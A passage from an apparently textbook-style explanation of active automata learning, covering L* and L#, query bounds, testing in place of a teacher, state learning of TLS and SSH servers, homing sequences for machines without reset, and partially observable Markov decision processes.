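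Suppose a small server understands only two messages, "hello" and "login", and always replies "ok" or "error". It has three states:

| State | Reply to hello | Reply to login |
|---|---|---|
| new | ok, becomes greeted | error, stays new |
| greeted | error, stays greeted | ok, becomes logged in |
| logged in | error, stays logged in | error, stays logged in |

The learner knows the two messages but has never seen this table.

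### Two kinds of question

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Dana Angluin, 1987) introduced a learner called L*, which asks a teacher two kinds of question. In an output query, L* asks what a sequence of inputs produces from the initial state. Angluin's machines only accept or reject a sequence, so she called this a membership query. In an equivalence query, L* asks whether a proposed model is right. If it is wrong, the teacher has to give a counterexample, a sequence on which the model and the machine differ. The number of questions L* needs grows only polynomially with the size of the machine and the length of the counterexamples.

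Output queries are easy to carry out on a server. The learner restarts it, sends the messages and records the replies.

L* keeps its results in a table, which Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, describe in detail. Each row belongs to a sequence that leads to some state, and each column to an experiment, a sequence that the learner sends next. For the login server, a finished table could look like this:

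| Sequence so far | Then hello | Then login |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | ok | error |
| hello | error | ok |
| hello, login | error | error |

If two sequences have the same row, L* treats them as leading to the same state. If they later turn out to behave differently, L* adds a column that separates them.

*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) presents L#, an algorithm that focuses instead on differences between states. Two states are "apart" once some input sequence has produced different outputs from them. Later observations can never overturn this finding, though they can overturn a judgement that two states are the same.

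### Learning the login server by hand

L# stores its observations in a tree. The root is the server's state after a restart, and each branch is a sequence of messages that the learner has tried. Several points in the tree may represent the same server state. The learner keeps a list of points already shown to be different states, which Vaandrager and colleagues call the basis. The points one message beyond the basis form the frontier. The learner has to find out whether each frontier point matches a state in the basis or is a new one.

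At first the basis contains only the root. The learner sends each message once after a restart and gets "ok" for hello and "error" for login. Nothing yet suggests that either message changes the server's state, so the learner proposes a model with a single state, which always gives these replies. The teacher rejects the model and gives the counterexample "hello, login". The model predicts "ok, error", but the server replies "ok, ok".

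The server therefore refuses a login at the root but accepts one after a hello. Because the same message gets different responses at these two points, the learner has discovered a second state, "greeted". The learner sends another hello from this state and gets an error.

The frontier now has three points. Since login separates the two known states, the learner sends it from each:

| Frontier point | Reply to login | Conclusion |
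|---|---|---|
| after login | error | not greeted, so new |
| after hello, hello | ok | not new, so greeted |
| after hello, login | error | not greeted, so new |

The last conclusion is wrong, because the learner doesn't know that there is a third state. Its second model has two states and predicts that the server starts afresh after a successful login. The teacher answers with "hello, login, hello". The model predicts that the last hello will get "ok", but the server replies with an error. The tree now looks like this:

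```
new
├─ hello: ok ──── greeted
│                 ├─ hello: error ── (greeted)
│                 │                  └─ login: ok
│                 └─ login: ok ───── third state
│                                    ├─ login: error
│                                    └─ hello: error
└─ login: error ─ (new)
                  └─ login: error
```

The point after "hello, login" was already apart from "greeted", because login gets an error at that point. It is now apart from "new" as well, because hello also gets an error at that point. A frontier point that is apart from every state in the basis must be a state the basis does not yet contain, so the learner adds it as "logged in".

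The learner still has to assign four frontier points to the three states. The point after "hello, hello" is already known to be "greeted", the only state that accepts a login. The point after "login" could be "new" or "logged in", and sending one hello determines which. The last two points come after a logged-in user sends another hello or login. For each, the learner sends hello in one query and login in another, and all four replies are errors. Only one three-state model now fits the tree, and the teacher accepts it. The learner has used 11 output queries and three equivalence queries.

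It could have saved two of these by letting its next message depend on the last reply. From an unidentified point, the learner sends login. If the reply is "ok", the state was "greeted". Otherwise the state has not changed, and the learner sends hello, which gets "ok" in the "new" state and an error in the "logged in" state. This kind of plan is called an adaptive distinguishing sequence. Vaandrager and colleagues added such sequences to L# and compared it with three established algorithms on models of network protocols and bank cards. L# with these sequences was among the fastest on every model.

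### How many queries it takes

Vaandrager and colleagues prove that L# needs O(kn² + n log m) output queries to learn a machine with n states and k inputs, if no counterexample is longer than m messages. This bound matches that of the best earlier algorithms.

The first term comes from placing the frontier points. A machine with n states has kn transitions, and the learner has to find out where each one leads. Each query rules out at least one of the known states, so the learner needs at most n − 1 queries per transition, or at most about kn² in total.

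The second term comes from the counterexamples. Each one reveals at least one new state, so the learner proposes at most n − 1 wrong models. But a counterexample can be thousands of messages long and contain a single step that matters. To find that step, the learner looks up which state the model predicts halfway through. It restarts the server, takes the shortest known route to that state and sends the second half. If the replies differ from the original ones, the model was already wrong by the halfway point. If they are the same, the learner has a shorter counterexample. Either way, the learner rules out about half the sequence, so searching 1,000 messages takes about ten queries. Rivest and Schapire introduced this binary search as an improvement to L*, in which the number of queries was originally proportional to m.

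Wissmann (2026), in *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning*, proved the bound for L# in Agda, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The formal version includes the constants: (k + 1)·n·(n + 1) + (n + 1)·⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1. For the login server, with two inputs, three states and counterexamples of at most three messages, the bound is 45 queries, and the run above took 14.

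Real programs also tend to need far fewer queries than the bound allows. In Vaandrager and colleagues' experiments, L# used between kn and 4kn output queries. For their largest model, with 66 states and 13 inputs, that is 858 to 3,432 queries, while kn² is about 57,000. But the learner can run out of memory first. Devices such as printer controllers may have thousands of states, and the prototype failed on an industrial benchmark with 3,410 states and 78 inputs because the tree would have needed about 25 million points.

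### Testing in place of a teacher

A real server cannot confirm that a learner's model is right, so in practice a testing program takes the teacher's place. It sends many input sequences to the server and compares the replies with the model's predictions. If a reply differs from the prediction, the program gives that sequence to the learner as a counterexample. If all the tests pass, the learner stops.

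Passing the tests doesn't prove that the model is right, because for any finite set of tests there is a wrong machine that passes them all (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026, *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*). For example, the server, like the taped-over door's lock, might contain a counter that runs out just after the longest test.

A limit on the number of states removes this problem. Testers call a set of tests k-complete for a model if it exposes every wrong machine that has at most k more states than the model. The standard way to construct one is the W-method, published in the 1970s:

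1. Restart the program and go to one of the model's states.
2. From there, send a sequence of k + 1 inputs. The first input checks a transition that the model already has, and the other k look for undiscovered states.
3. Send further inputs that separate the model's states from one another, to check that the program has ended up where the model predicts.

The tester repeats this for every state and every sequence of k + 1 inputs. With s states and i inputs, there are s × i^(k+1) combinations, so each extra state multiplies the work by the number of inputs. For a model with ten states, the numbers are as follows:

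| Undiscovered states allowed | 10 inputs | 200 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 400,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 80 million |
| 3 | 100,000 | 16 billion |

At ten tests a second, 100,000 tests take under three hours and 16 billion take about 50 years. The third step usually adds to these times, because it can require several tests for each combination. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) worked with programs that had up to 200 inputs and considered complete testing of these programs feasible only for k up to 2 (*Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*).

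Choosing tests more cleverly can't avoid the exponential growth in general, because the undiscovered states might form a combination lock. But knowledge about the program can still reduce the testing. For example, many protocols never recover from a fatal error, so a test can stop at the first one. Kruger, Junges and Rot illustrate this with a toy protocol and seven tests of two or three messages each. Stopping at the first error shortens every test by one message. If the tester also knows in advance which sequences cause errors, only one test of two messages remains.

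Most large experiments use random tests, which often find errors quickly but cannot guarantee after a finite time that the model is correct. If random testing continued forever, it would eventually expose any wrong model, since every sequence has some chance of coming up. In formal learning theory terms, the learner would identify the server in the limit but could never confirm that it had finished.

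Mascherbauer and Aichernig wrote L* in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, and proved theorems about the program itself in about 2,400 lines of code. They showed that L* always stops if the hidden machine is finite and the counterexamples are genuine, and that the learned machine is never larger than the smallest correct one. But the learned machine is sure to be correct only if the teacher recognises every wrong model, which a random tester does not.

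Mascherbauer and Aichernig also ran the program with a random tester on a machine that checks whether a word contains an even number of a's and an even number of b's. L* returned a model with four states. They already had a correct machine with four states, and one of their theorems implies that the two must be the same. This showed that the model was right, which the tests alone had not done. By the same argument, a learner that knows the true number of states can stop testing once its model has that many states and fits the replies.

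Wissmann also proved that if the teacher only says yes or no and gives no counterexamples, no algorithm can learn every machine with a polynomial number of queries. On a combination lock, each rejected guess may rule out only one combination, but a counterexample can reveal the right one at once.

### Learning from recorded traffic

A learner might have only a recording of other people's connections to the server. In *Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations*, De Ruiter and Poll (2015) mention that researchers used this kind of passive learning to infer the protocol of a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) from its traffic.

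Suppose every connection in the recording consists of a hello and a login, and the server replies "ok" to both. The smallest machine that fits the recording has one state and always replies "ok". It would accept a login without a hello, which the real server refuses. Users who follow the protocol may never send the sequence that would expose this mistake.

Even with varied recordings, finding the smallest machine that fits them can be very hard. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that deciding whether some machine with at most n states fits a given set of recordings is NP-complete. An efficient method that worked in every case would therefore give efficient methods for a large family of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

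The difficulty resembles colouring a map. The learner can arrange its recordings in a tree, as L# does, and give each point a colour for its state. Points that are apart need different colours. If the recordings don't separate two points, the learner has to guess whether they are the same state, and each guess restricts the choices for other points. An active learner can instead send the message that separates them.

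### Flaws in TLS and SSH servers

TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, begins with a "handshake" in which the two computers agree on secret keys. Each side ends the handshake with a "Finished" message, which lets the other side check that both saw the same messages. They should exchange data only after these checks.

De Ruiter and Poll used a version of L* to learn models of nine TLS implementations. They wrote a program that turns abstract inputs such as "Finished" into real messages, which requires computing and storing the right keys. For servers they used an alphabet of eight messages, so the models describe how a server responds to those messages in any order, but not how it handles a malformed certificate or a message outside the list.

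They tested each model with a W-method that stopped extending a sequence once the server had closed the connection. For one server, this reduced the number of tests by a factor of more than 15. The testing still needed more sequences than the learning:

| Server | States | Learning queries | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GnuTLS 3.3.8 | 12 | 1,370 | 5,613 | 45 minutes |
| GnuTLS 3.3.12 | 7 | 456 | 1,347 | 9 minutes |
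| mbed TLS 1.3.10 | 8 | 520 | 2,939 | 39 minutes |

De Ruiter and Poll then examined the models by hand, looking for unnecessary states and unexpected routes to the exchange of data. They found new security flaws in GnuTLS, OpenSSL and Java's standard TLS library.

The GnuTLS model had a second, "shadow" path through the handshake. A client entered it by sending a heartbeat request, a message meant only to keep a connection alive. The handshake seemed to continue normally but failed at the end. The source code showed that the heartbeat request emptied the buffer of handshake messages that GnuTLS used to compute the final check. Version 3.3.12 no longer had the extra states, so its model is smaller.

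Each server had a different model, even though they all implemented the same protocol. An outsider can use these differences to work out which software a server is running.

Results were similar for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. An earlier team learned models of three SSH servers, and the models had between 17 and 66 states. According to Pellen and colleagues, that team checked the models against 12 requirements from the protocol's specification and found that every server violated at least one.

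These researchers ran the software on their own machines, but Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, tried to learn TLS servers over the internet, where one address may lead to several computers running different software. The same messages can then get different replies, which a deterministic model does not allow. Slow replies cause a similar problem, because the learner can't tell a delayed reply from no reply. When a sequence gave inconsistent results, Maehren and colleagues repeated it seven times and used the most common result.

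Maehren and colleagues started with 7,337 domains whose owners generally welcome security research, and obtained 1,304 models, using up to 60 different inputs. Using more inputs can expose more flaws but also takes more queries, so they began with small sets of messages and added to them in stages. At 11 domains, a client could get around the check that both sides saw the same handshake. Two others were vulnerable to a padding oracle attack, in which an attacker decrypts text by observing how a server reacts to altered messages.

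### How often a learned model is wrong

Anyone can confirm a flaw found through a model by sending the same messages to the real server, but confirming that the rest of the model is correct is much harder. In *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World*, Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues (2026) measured how often learners learn an incorrect model, using 596 TLS implementations for which the correct models were already available. The implementations had only 22 different models between them, each with 6 to 14 states.

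They learned each implementation from scratch with L# and used testing in place of the teacher. With about 2.6 million interactions in total, 75.9% of the learned models were wrong. More thorough testing raised the total to 14.3 million interactions, or about 24,000 per implementation, and 32.6% of the models were still wrong. L# always finds the right model with a perfect teacher, so these errors remained because the tests missed the sequences that would have exposed them.

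Recognising a known program is easier than learning a new one. A few well-chosen sequences are enough to distinguish all the models on a list, but they can produce a wrong match if the list is incomplete. When Kruger and colleagues removed half of the 22 models, this kind of matching gave the wrong answer for 45.9% of the implementations and rarely reported that no model fitted.

Their own method, INFERNAL, first looks for a match among the known models and then tests it further. If the match fails, INFERNAL learns a new model, using the known ones as a guide, and adds it to the list. Starting with 11 of the 22 models, it misidentified 0.7% of the implementations, compared with 32.9% for learning from scratch, and used about a quarter of the interactions (3.5 million instead of 14.2 million). Most of the implementations behaved identically to others in the set, which favours a method that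 reuses models. INFERNAL would save far fewer interactions on unrelated programs.

### Finding faults without a complete model

The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuits onto computer chips. Vaandrager and colleagues report that an earlier study applied learning algorithms to 202 software components from these machines and obtained models of 134 within a time limit. For the rest, the main obstacle was testing the proposed models. Engineers can use models like these to check that a rewritten component behaves the same way as the old one.

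If the aim is only to find faults, the learner may not need to finish the model. In black-box checking, the learner compares each proposed model with a list of rules that the program should obey, such as "no data before login". If the model breaks a rule, the learner tries the sequence that broke it on the real program, rather than searching at random. If the program breaks the rule too, the learner has found a fault. If not, the sequence is a counterexample that the learner can use to improve the model.

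Pellen and colleagues tested this on 77 models of protocol software and industrial controllers. When it was possible to learn the whole model, black-box checking found violations with an average of 3.4% of the queries needed to learn the model first and check it afterwards. Most of the saving came from testing, which needed only 1.9% as many sequences, while learning needed 27.2% as many.

They also compared black-box checking with conventional testing, which derives tests from the rules without learning a model. On the faults they compared, black-box checking needed an average of 260 queries and conventional testing needed 1,498. Conventional testing missed about 30% of the violations, even though it was allowed ten times as many tests.

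Thirty of the 77 models came from a programming competition and imitated ASML's controller software. Black-box checking found 94% of the violations in these 30, although some were too large to learn completely. One had 3,966 states, but partial models averaging 29 states were enough to show that it broke five of its 17 rules.

All these programs were simulations of models from earlier studies, so in most of the experiments Pellen and colleagues could stop testing as soon as the learner had the right model. Someone working with a real program would not know when that had happened and would have to keep testing, so learning the complete model would take even longer.

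### Messages that carry numbers

The methods described so far assume a short list of inputs. TCP, the protocol that delivers most internet data in the right order, attaches a sequence number to each message, and the receiver's reaction depends on how that number relates to earlier ones. Treating every possible number as a separate input would make the lists of inputs and states enormous.

A register automaton is a state machine that can also store values and compare them with later ones. The learner finds out which values a program stores by varying the numbers in the inputs. If the program replies differently to the sequence a(1), b(1) than to a(1), b(2), it must have stored the number that came with a.

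Fiterău-Broștean, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) report in *Leveraging Restrictions to Optimize Register Automata Learning* that models of this kind have uncovered bugs in TCP implementations, but that the earlier algorithms scaled badly as the number of stored values grew. If three different numbers have already appeared and the learner has two more messages to send, the new numbers can match the old ones or each other in 17 ways. An earlier algorithm tries all 17. Fiterău-Broștean and colleagues' algorithm records which matches have mattered before, and can usually separate two states with a single test.

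Fiterău-Broștean and colleagues tried the new algorithm on five servers for DTLS, a version of TLS for connections that may lose messages. On the OpenSSL server, it needed 653 tests and 7.3 minutes, compared with 3,257 tests and 36.5 minutes for the earlier algorithm. On the other four, it needed between 18% and about 40% as many tests as the earlier one. These totals leave out the search for counterexamples. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave each algorithm the same counterexample, a completed handshake, and stopped once the model could reproduce it.

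## A finite-state world that cannot be restarted

A tester who restarts a server before every query knows that each query begins in the same state. A robot exploring a building cannot do this, and restarting some software is slow or impossible. Without a restart, each experiment begins in the state where the last one ended.

The taped-over door shows why this matters. The agent can see whether the door is open, but not whether a closed door is locked. It finds the door closed and tries the handle, and the door opens. Later it finds the door closed again, turns the key and tries the handle, and the door stays closed. An agent that doesn't know the rules can't tell whether the key made the difference or the door was already in a different state. If it could start both experiments from the same state, it would know that the key was responsible.

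### Working out where the machine has ended up

Moore's experimenter wanted to find a machine's starting state, which can be impossible. But an experimenter who has a diagram of the machine can always find the state it ends up in, provided every two states are distinguishable. This is done with a homing sequence, a sequence of actions for which the observations determine the final state, whatever the starting state.

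For the taped-over door, using the handle once is a homing sequence:

| Starting state | Seen before | Seen after | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | closed | shut |
| shut | closed | open | open |
| locked | closed | closed | locked |

A homing sequence lets the agent identify its current state, whereas a reset puts it in a state of its choice. Some machines have a sequence that forces them into one state wherever they start, but the door doesn't. The handle swaps "open" and "shut", and the key swaps "shut" and "locked", so any sequence of actions takes the three starting states to three different final states.

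Other machines need longer homing sequences. Suppose a door opens on the third knock and closes on the next one. It has three closed states and one open state. If an agent knocks once and sees "closed, closed", the door could be one or two knocks from opening. After a second knock, the agent always knows which state the door is in, so two knocks are a homing sequence.

*The Design and Analysis of Efficient Learning Algorithms* (Schapire, 1991) gives a general method for constructing a homing sequence from the diagram. The method starts with the empty sequence. Whenever two starting states produce the same observations but lead to different final states, it appends a sequence that separates those final states. Each addition creates at least one new pattern of observations. A machine with n states can produce at most n patterns, so n − 1 additions are enough. Each adds at most n − 1 actions,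 so the total length is at most (n − 1)².

For the door that opens on the third knock, the bound is nine actions, although two are enough. For a machine with 100 states, the bound is 9,801 actions. The length of the shortest homing sequence does grow in proportion to n² for some machines, and finding the shortest one is NP-complete.

### One copy of the learner for each result

A learner that doesn't have the diagram can't use this method. But *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (Rivest and Schapire, 1989) showed how to learn the machine and a homing sequence together.

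Suppose first that someone tells the learner that using the handle is a homing sequence, but not which final state each result indicates. The same result still always indicates the same final state, so the learner could pick one result, such as "closed, closed", and use it in place of a restart. Each time that result came up, the learner would carry out the next query of L*, the learning algorithm for machines with a reset. But on some machines the chosen result might hardly ever recur.

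Rivest and Schapire's algorithm instead runs a separate copy of L* for each result of the homing sequence. Each copy treats the state the sequence ends in, given that result, as the initial state. The learner carries out the homing sequence, then lets the copy that matches the result make one query. There are at most n copies, and one makes progress each time. The learner stops as soon as any copy has a correct model. The robot with a pebble kept several maps for the same reason.

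If the learner doesn't know a homing sequence, it starts with the empty one and repairs it. For the taped-over door, this works as follows:

1. With an empty sequence, the result is just what the learner sees now. There are two copies, one for "open" and one for "closed".
2. The "closed" copy tries the handle, and the door opens.
3. On another occasion, the same copy tries the handle and the door stays closed. "Closed" must therefore cover at least two states.
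4. The learner adds the action that exposed the contradiction, using the handle, to its homing sequence. The sequence is now correct.

A contradiction can go undetected if a copy never repeats an experiment. The copy then mixes data from different starting states and may seem to find more states than the machine has. Suppose the machine has n states and the copy has listed n + 1 sequences that seem to lead to different states. At least two of these sequences must lead to the same state from the machine's current state, so at least one of the recorded results that distinguish them must be wrong for the current state.

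The learner picks two of the sequences at random and repeats one of the experiments that separated them. The chance of exposing a contradiction is at least 1/(n(n + 1)). With 20 states, that is at least one in 420, so about 1,260 attempts give at least a 95% chance of finding one. The learner doesn't need to know n, because it can start with a small guess and keep doubling it.

In the first version of the algorithm, the learner discards every copy when it lengthens the sequence. A later version uses an *adaptive* homing sequence, in which the next action depends on what the learner has seen. At the door, the learner tries the handle if it sees "closed" and does nothing more if it sees "open", so it has to discard only the "closed" copy. This reduces the total number of copies from as many as n² to at most 2n − 1.

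The copies still duplicate work. Both "open" and "closed, then open" leave the learner at the open door, but it doesn't detect this and learns the machine twice from the same state. Schapire thought merging the copies would probably save time, but couldn't find a way to do it.

### Where the learner still needs a teacher

Each copy of L* still needs a teacher to provide counterexamples to wrong models. A homing sequence also doesn't help the learner find the one sequence that opens a combination lock, and that search can take exponentially many experiments even with a reset.

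Schapire suggests that a robot could get counterexamples by using its model to predict what it will see. When a prediction fails, the actions leading up to the failure are a counterexample. As with random tests, this method never confirms that a model is right.

Schapire tried this in three simulated worlds, with a robot that took random actions until a prediction failed. One was a randomly generated graph. In another, the robot moved like a knight on a chessboard and could see only the colour of its square. A knight's move always changes the colour, so the robot could learn something new only near the edges, where some moves failed. In the third, the robot walked around a crossword grid and saw either a black square or the colour of the wall ahead. The largest version of each gave these results:

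| World | States | Actions | Moves | Moves per transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 400 | 3 | 1,757,720 | 1,465 |
| Knight's moves | 400 | 8 | 8,329,257 | 2,603 |
| Crossword | 416 | 3 | 8,850,079 | 7,091 |

If the states had been visible, one trial of each transition would have been enough. The totals are nevertheless far below the theoretical bound. If counterexamples are about as long as the number of states, n, the bound grows roughly as n⁵, which is about 10 trillion for 400 states. Schapire still considered the method too slow for a real robot, which at one move a second would need 102 days to learn the crossword environment.

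Getting the shortest possible counterexamples from a teacher did not always help the robot learn faster. On the largest random graph, it needed about 3 million moves with the teacher, compared with 1.8 million when it found its own counterexamples. Schapire tentatively suggests that the longer sequences from random walks made better homing sequences.

### Counting tests instead of states

A Rubik's cube has about 10^19 states, far too many for a learner to list. In their earlier work, Rivest and Schapire avoided this problem by counting tests instead. A test is a sequence of actions followed by a yes/no question about what the agent then sees. Two tests are equivalent if, from any given state, both have the same answer. The *diversity* of an environment is the number of tests, counting equivalent ones once.

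If the only question is whether the taped-over door is open, its diversity is three:

| Test | If open | If shut | If locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: look | yes | no | no |
| B: use the handle, look | no | yes | no |
| C: turn the key, use the handle, look | no | no | yes |

Every longer test is equivalent to one of these. For example, using the handle twice and then looking is equivalent to A.

The model consists of the current answers to the three tests and a rule for how each action changes them. Using the handle swaps the answers to A and B, and turning the key swaps the answers to B and C. This model is enough to predict everything the agent will see.

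The door has as many tests as states, so this saves nothing. But suppose an agent can see only the leftmost bit of a 32-bit register, and can flip that bit or rotate the register in either direction. The register has about 4.3 billion states, but its diversity is only 64, with one test for each bit and one for its opposite.

Diversity can also be much larger than the number of states. Rivest and Schapire prove that for an environment with n states it lies between log₂ n and 2^n, and that neither bound can be improved. Counting tests therefore helps only in environments with a suitable structure.

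### Comparing two tests without going back

To learn the model, the agent has to find out which tests are equivalent. Two tests are not equivalent if they give different answers in even one state, but to show this the agent has to reach such a state and find both answers there.

Rivest and Schapire solve both problems for *permutation environments*, in which no action takes two different states to the same state. The door, the register and the cube are all permutation environments.

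The agent can use what it has already learned to reach a state where it knows the answer to one test, and then run the other test there. Suppose it sees that the door is open and then uses the handle. The handle swaps the answers to A and B, so the agent knows without running B that its answer is now "yes". It can then run an unfamiliar test from the same state and compare the two answers.

The agent takes a random walk to reach a state where two given inequivalent tests have different answers. With k actions and diversity D, a walk of 2kD⁴·ln D steps has at least a 1/(2D) chance of ending in such a state. By repeating these walks, the agent can learn the model with any desired confidence and without a teacher.

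Rivest and Schapire tested two programs on five small worlds. The table gives the lower number of moves where both programs learned the same world:

| World | States | Diversity | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little Prince's planet | 4 | 4 | 303 |
| Car radio | 27 | 9 | 27,695 |
| 5 × 5 grid | about 10^11 | 27 | 583,195 |
| Rubik's cube | about 10^19 | 54 | 58,311 |
| 32-bit register | 4.3 billion | 64 | 52,436 |

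The robot could see only three of the cube's 54 tiles at a time. It could turn the front face and rotate the whole cube about two axes. It learned a model in about two minutes on a 1980s computer, after visiting only about one in 100 trillion of the cube's states.

The formula would require about 200 million steps for a single random walk on the cube. The programs used much shorter walks, which Rivest and Schapire had found to be enough in practice, so the proof does not cover this result.

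The grid and the car radio are not permutation environments, because painting a grid square erases its old colour and storing a new station on the radio erases the old one. In such environments, the agent repeats a test's actions until the answers settle into a cycle. With diversity D, this takes at most D repetitions, and the cycle is no longer than D. The agent can then predict the test's next answer and run a different test instead. Rivest and Schapire had no proof that this always leads to a correct model, although they later found an algorithm that uses a teacher and provably works for all finite deterministic environments.

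Walls around the grid would cause difficulties, because the effect of stepping forward would then depend on whether the robot was facing one. But learning takes far fewer moves if the agent can always see the answers to all the tests. It then needs at most kD² moves, or 12,288 for the register, and no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

### Worlds that a random walk can cover

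Permutation environments don't need a teacher because they have no states that are hard to reach. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* (Ron and Rubinfeld, 1997) extends this result to other machines without such states. The paper defines cover time as the smallest number of random steps that gives at least a 50% chance of visiting every state, whatever the starting state.

In a ring of 20 rooms with two-way passages, a random walk visits every room after an average of 190 moves. It has at least a 50% chance of doing so within twice that number, so the cover time is at most 380. In the 20-room combination lock, a random walk takes about a million moves on average just to reach the last room.

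Ron and Rubinfeld's learner needs neither a reset nor a teacher, and its running time grows polynomially with the cover time. Before each use of its candidate homing sequence, it takes a random walk so that it starts from varied states. It also repeats its experiments often enough to detect a wrong candidate. A second version works even if each observation has a fixed chance, below one half, of being wrong.

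The learner must know an upper bound on the cover time. Without one, it couldn't efficiently distinguish a combination lock from a machine with a single state, since the two look the same until the lock opens. With the bound, the learner doesn't need a teacher to confirm that there is nothing left to find.

### Learning from a walk that someone else chooses

Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1996), in *Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks*, consider a learner that can't choose its actions. It watches one unbroken random walk and tries to predict each observation. An opponent may design the connections between states, but a coin toss decides which of two observations each state gives.

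The random observations make states easy to tell apart. In a machine with 100 states, telling two of them apart can take up to 99 actions. If the observations are random, there is a 95% chance that about 35 actions are enough for every pair of distinguishable states.

The learner relies on *local* homing sequences, each of which only has to identify one state. It doesn't know these sequences, so it tries every combination of actions and observations of a certain length. Whenever one of these combinations occurs, the learner starts or resumes a copy of a simpler algorithm that needs a reset. It discards a copy that makes a wrong prediction or finds too many states. A copy based on a genuine local homing sequence always starts from the same state, so the learner doesn't discard it.

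Freund and colleagues prove that the expected number of mistakes, including the times when the learner makes no prediction, grows only polynomially with the number of states. Making few mistakes is a weaker goal than recovering the transition system, because if the random walk almost never reaches some part of the machine, the learner can predict well without learning anything about that part.

### Software without a restart

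Software testers have adapted homing sequences to programs that are difficult to restart. The method in *Inferring Finite State Machines Without Reset Using State Identification Sequences* (Groz, Simao and colleagues, 2015) needs no teacher, but it assumes more at the start. The learner knows an upper limit on the number of states and has a set of input sequences, called W, whose outputs together distinguish every state from the others. These sequences might come from an earlier version of the software. The number of inputs needed grows polynomially with the number of states, with an exponent that depends on how many sequences W contains.

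A later method, hW-inference, builds the homing sequence h and the set W as it learns. The learner runs h to find out where it is, then uses the sequences in W to identify that state and the states its transitions lead to. If the results conflict, it extends h or W.

*Using Adaptive Sequences for Learning Non-Resettable FSMs* (2019) describes an adaptive version of hW-inference that starts with only the list of possible inputs. It can learn machines with hundreds of states and is competitive with algorithms that use a reset. It avoids almost all equivalence queries, but the learner may still need outside help to find a missing state. The original hW-inference can run forever on some machines, while a modified version always stops if it starts with a correct homing sequence.

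Groz, Oriat and colleagues (2023) extend hW-inference to programs that store values as well as move between states. They use hW-inference to learn the states and genetic programming to work out how the stored values change. Genetic programming improves candidate formulas by a process modelled on evolution.

### Moves that the agent cannot undo

All these methods for recovering a whole machine require the machine to be strongly connected. Otherwise, a single move can put part of it permanently out of reach, as when the key snaps off in the lock.

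Suppose a robot stands on a landing between two doors. The left door leads to a cellar and the right door to an attic, and each door locks behind the robot.

| State | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|
| landing | cellar | attic |
| cellar | stays in the cellar | stays in the cellar |
| attic | stays in the attic | stays in the attic |

The table has six entries, but the robot can fill in only three. It can try one door on the landing and then both actions in the room beyond. No strategy does better, because once the robot has tried one door, it can never try the other. With a reset or a second robot, two runs could fill in the whole table.

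Rivest and Schapire point out that a learner without a reset will eventually enter a group of states that it can't leave, and can then learn only about that group. They conclude that assuming the environment is strongly connected loses little generality. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict what the learner will see from then on. But the learner may no longer be able to reach the states that mattered, and it may not be able to function in those that remain.

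Thorough exploration makes an agent more likely to fall into a trap. If each exploratory move has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading into one, an agent that makes 50,000 such moves has a 99.3% chance of being trapped. Schapire's robot made almost nine million moves in the crossword.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2021) prove that a reward-seeking agent that is "asymptotically optimal" will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its behaviour eventually becomes as good as the best possible in every environment of a very broad class, which includes all environments whose probabilities a computer program can generate.

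Suppose an agent decides never again to go near a cliff. Some environment in the class matches everything the agent has seen, but gives the highest possible reward forever to an agent that jumps. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent would have to try jumping at some point. The same argument applies to anything else it could do, so it must keep trying everything. If the cliff is deadly, the agent eventually dies, unless it first loses the ability to jump.

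The theorem also assumes that the real environment never offers the agent a reward close to the maximum. An agent that already had such a reward could stop exploring, because it would have almost nothing to gain. The breadth of the class matters too, because an agent that could rule out in advance every environment that rewards jumping would have no reason to test the cliff.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter argue that this assumption may have led researchers towards exploration methods that are unsuitable for dangerous environments. They propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from watching. In the long run, Mentee provably does at least about as well as the mentor, but it is not guaranteed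 to match the best possible behaviour. It also does not recover the full transition system, because it need never find out what happens in places the mentor avoids.

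## Hidden states and random outcomes

Suppose a box shows heads or tails once a second. It might have a single state that shows either side with probability 1/2, or it might have two states, one always showing heads and one always showing tails, with each equally likely to come next. Any particular run of n results has probability 1/2^n in both cases, so an observer can't tell which kind of box it is, however many results they see.

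When the same action gives different results in a deterministic world, there must be a hidden state, as with the door that takes two knocks to open. In a random world, the difference could be due to chance.

*Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Amiri and Magnússon, 2025) makes a similar argument about environments that switch at random between hidden modes, such as a wireless network that is sometimes congested. It proves that for any method of guessing the current mode, there is an environment with m modes in which the guess is right only one time in m. But all the modes in that environment behave identically, so a wrong guess does no harm. The paper suggests ignoring the modes, and proves that Q-learning then finds the best policy for the average of the modes. An agent on a network that stays congested for an hour at a time could do better than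 this policy by paying attention to its recent failures.

### Partially observable Markov decision processes

The standard model for worlds like these is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of:

- a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations
- the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′
- the probability O(o | s) that the agent observes o in state s
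- the probability of starting in each state.

In some versions, the observation also depends on the action. If the agent has a goal, the model includes rewards. An ordinary Markov decision process is a POMDP in which every observation identifies the state. A deterministic machine is a POMDP in which every transition and observation has probability 0 or 1.

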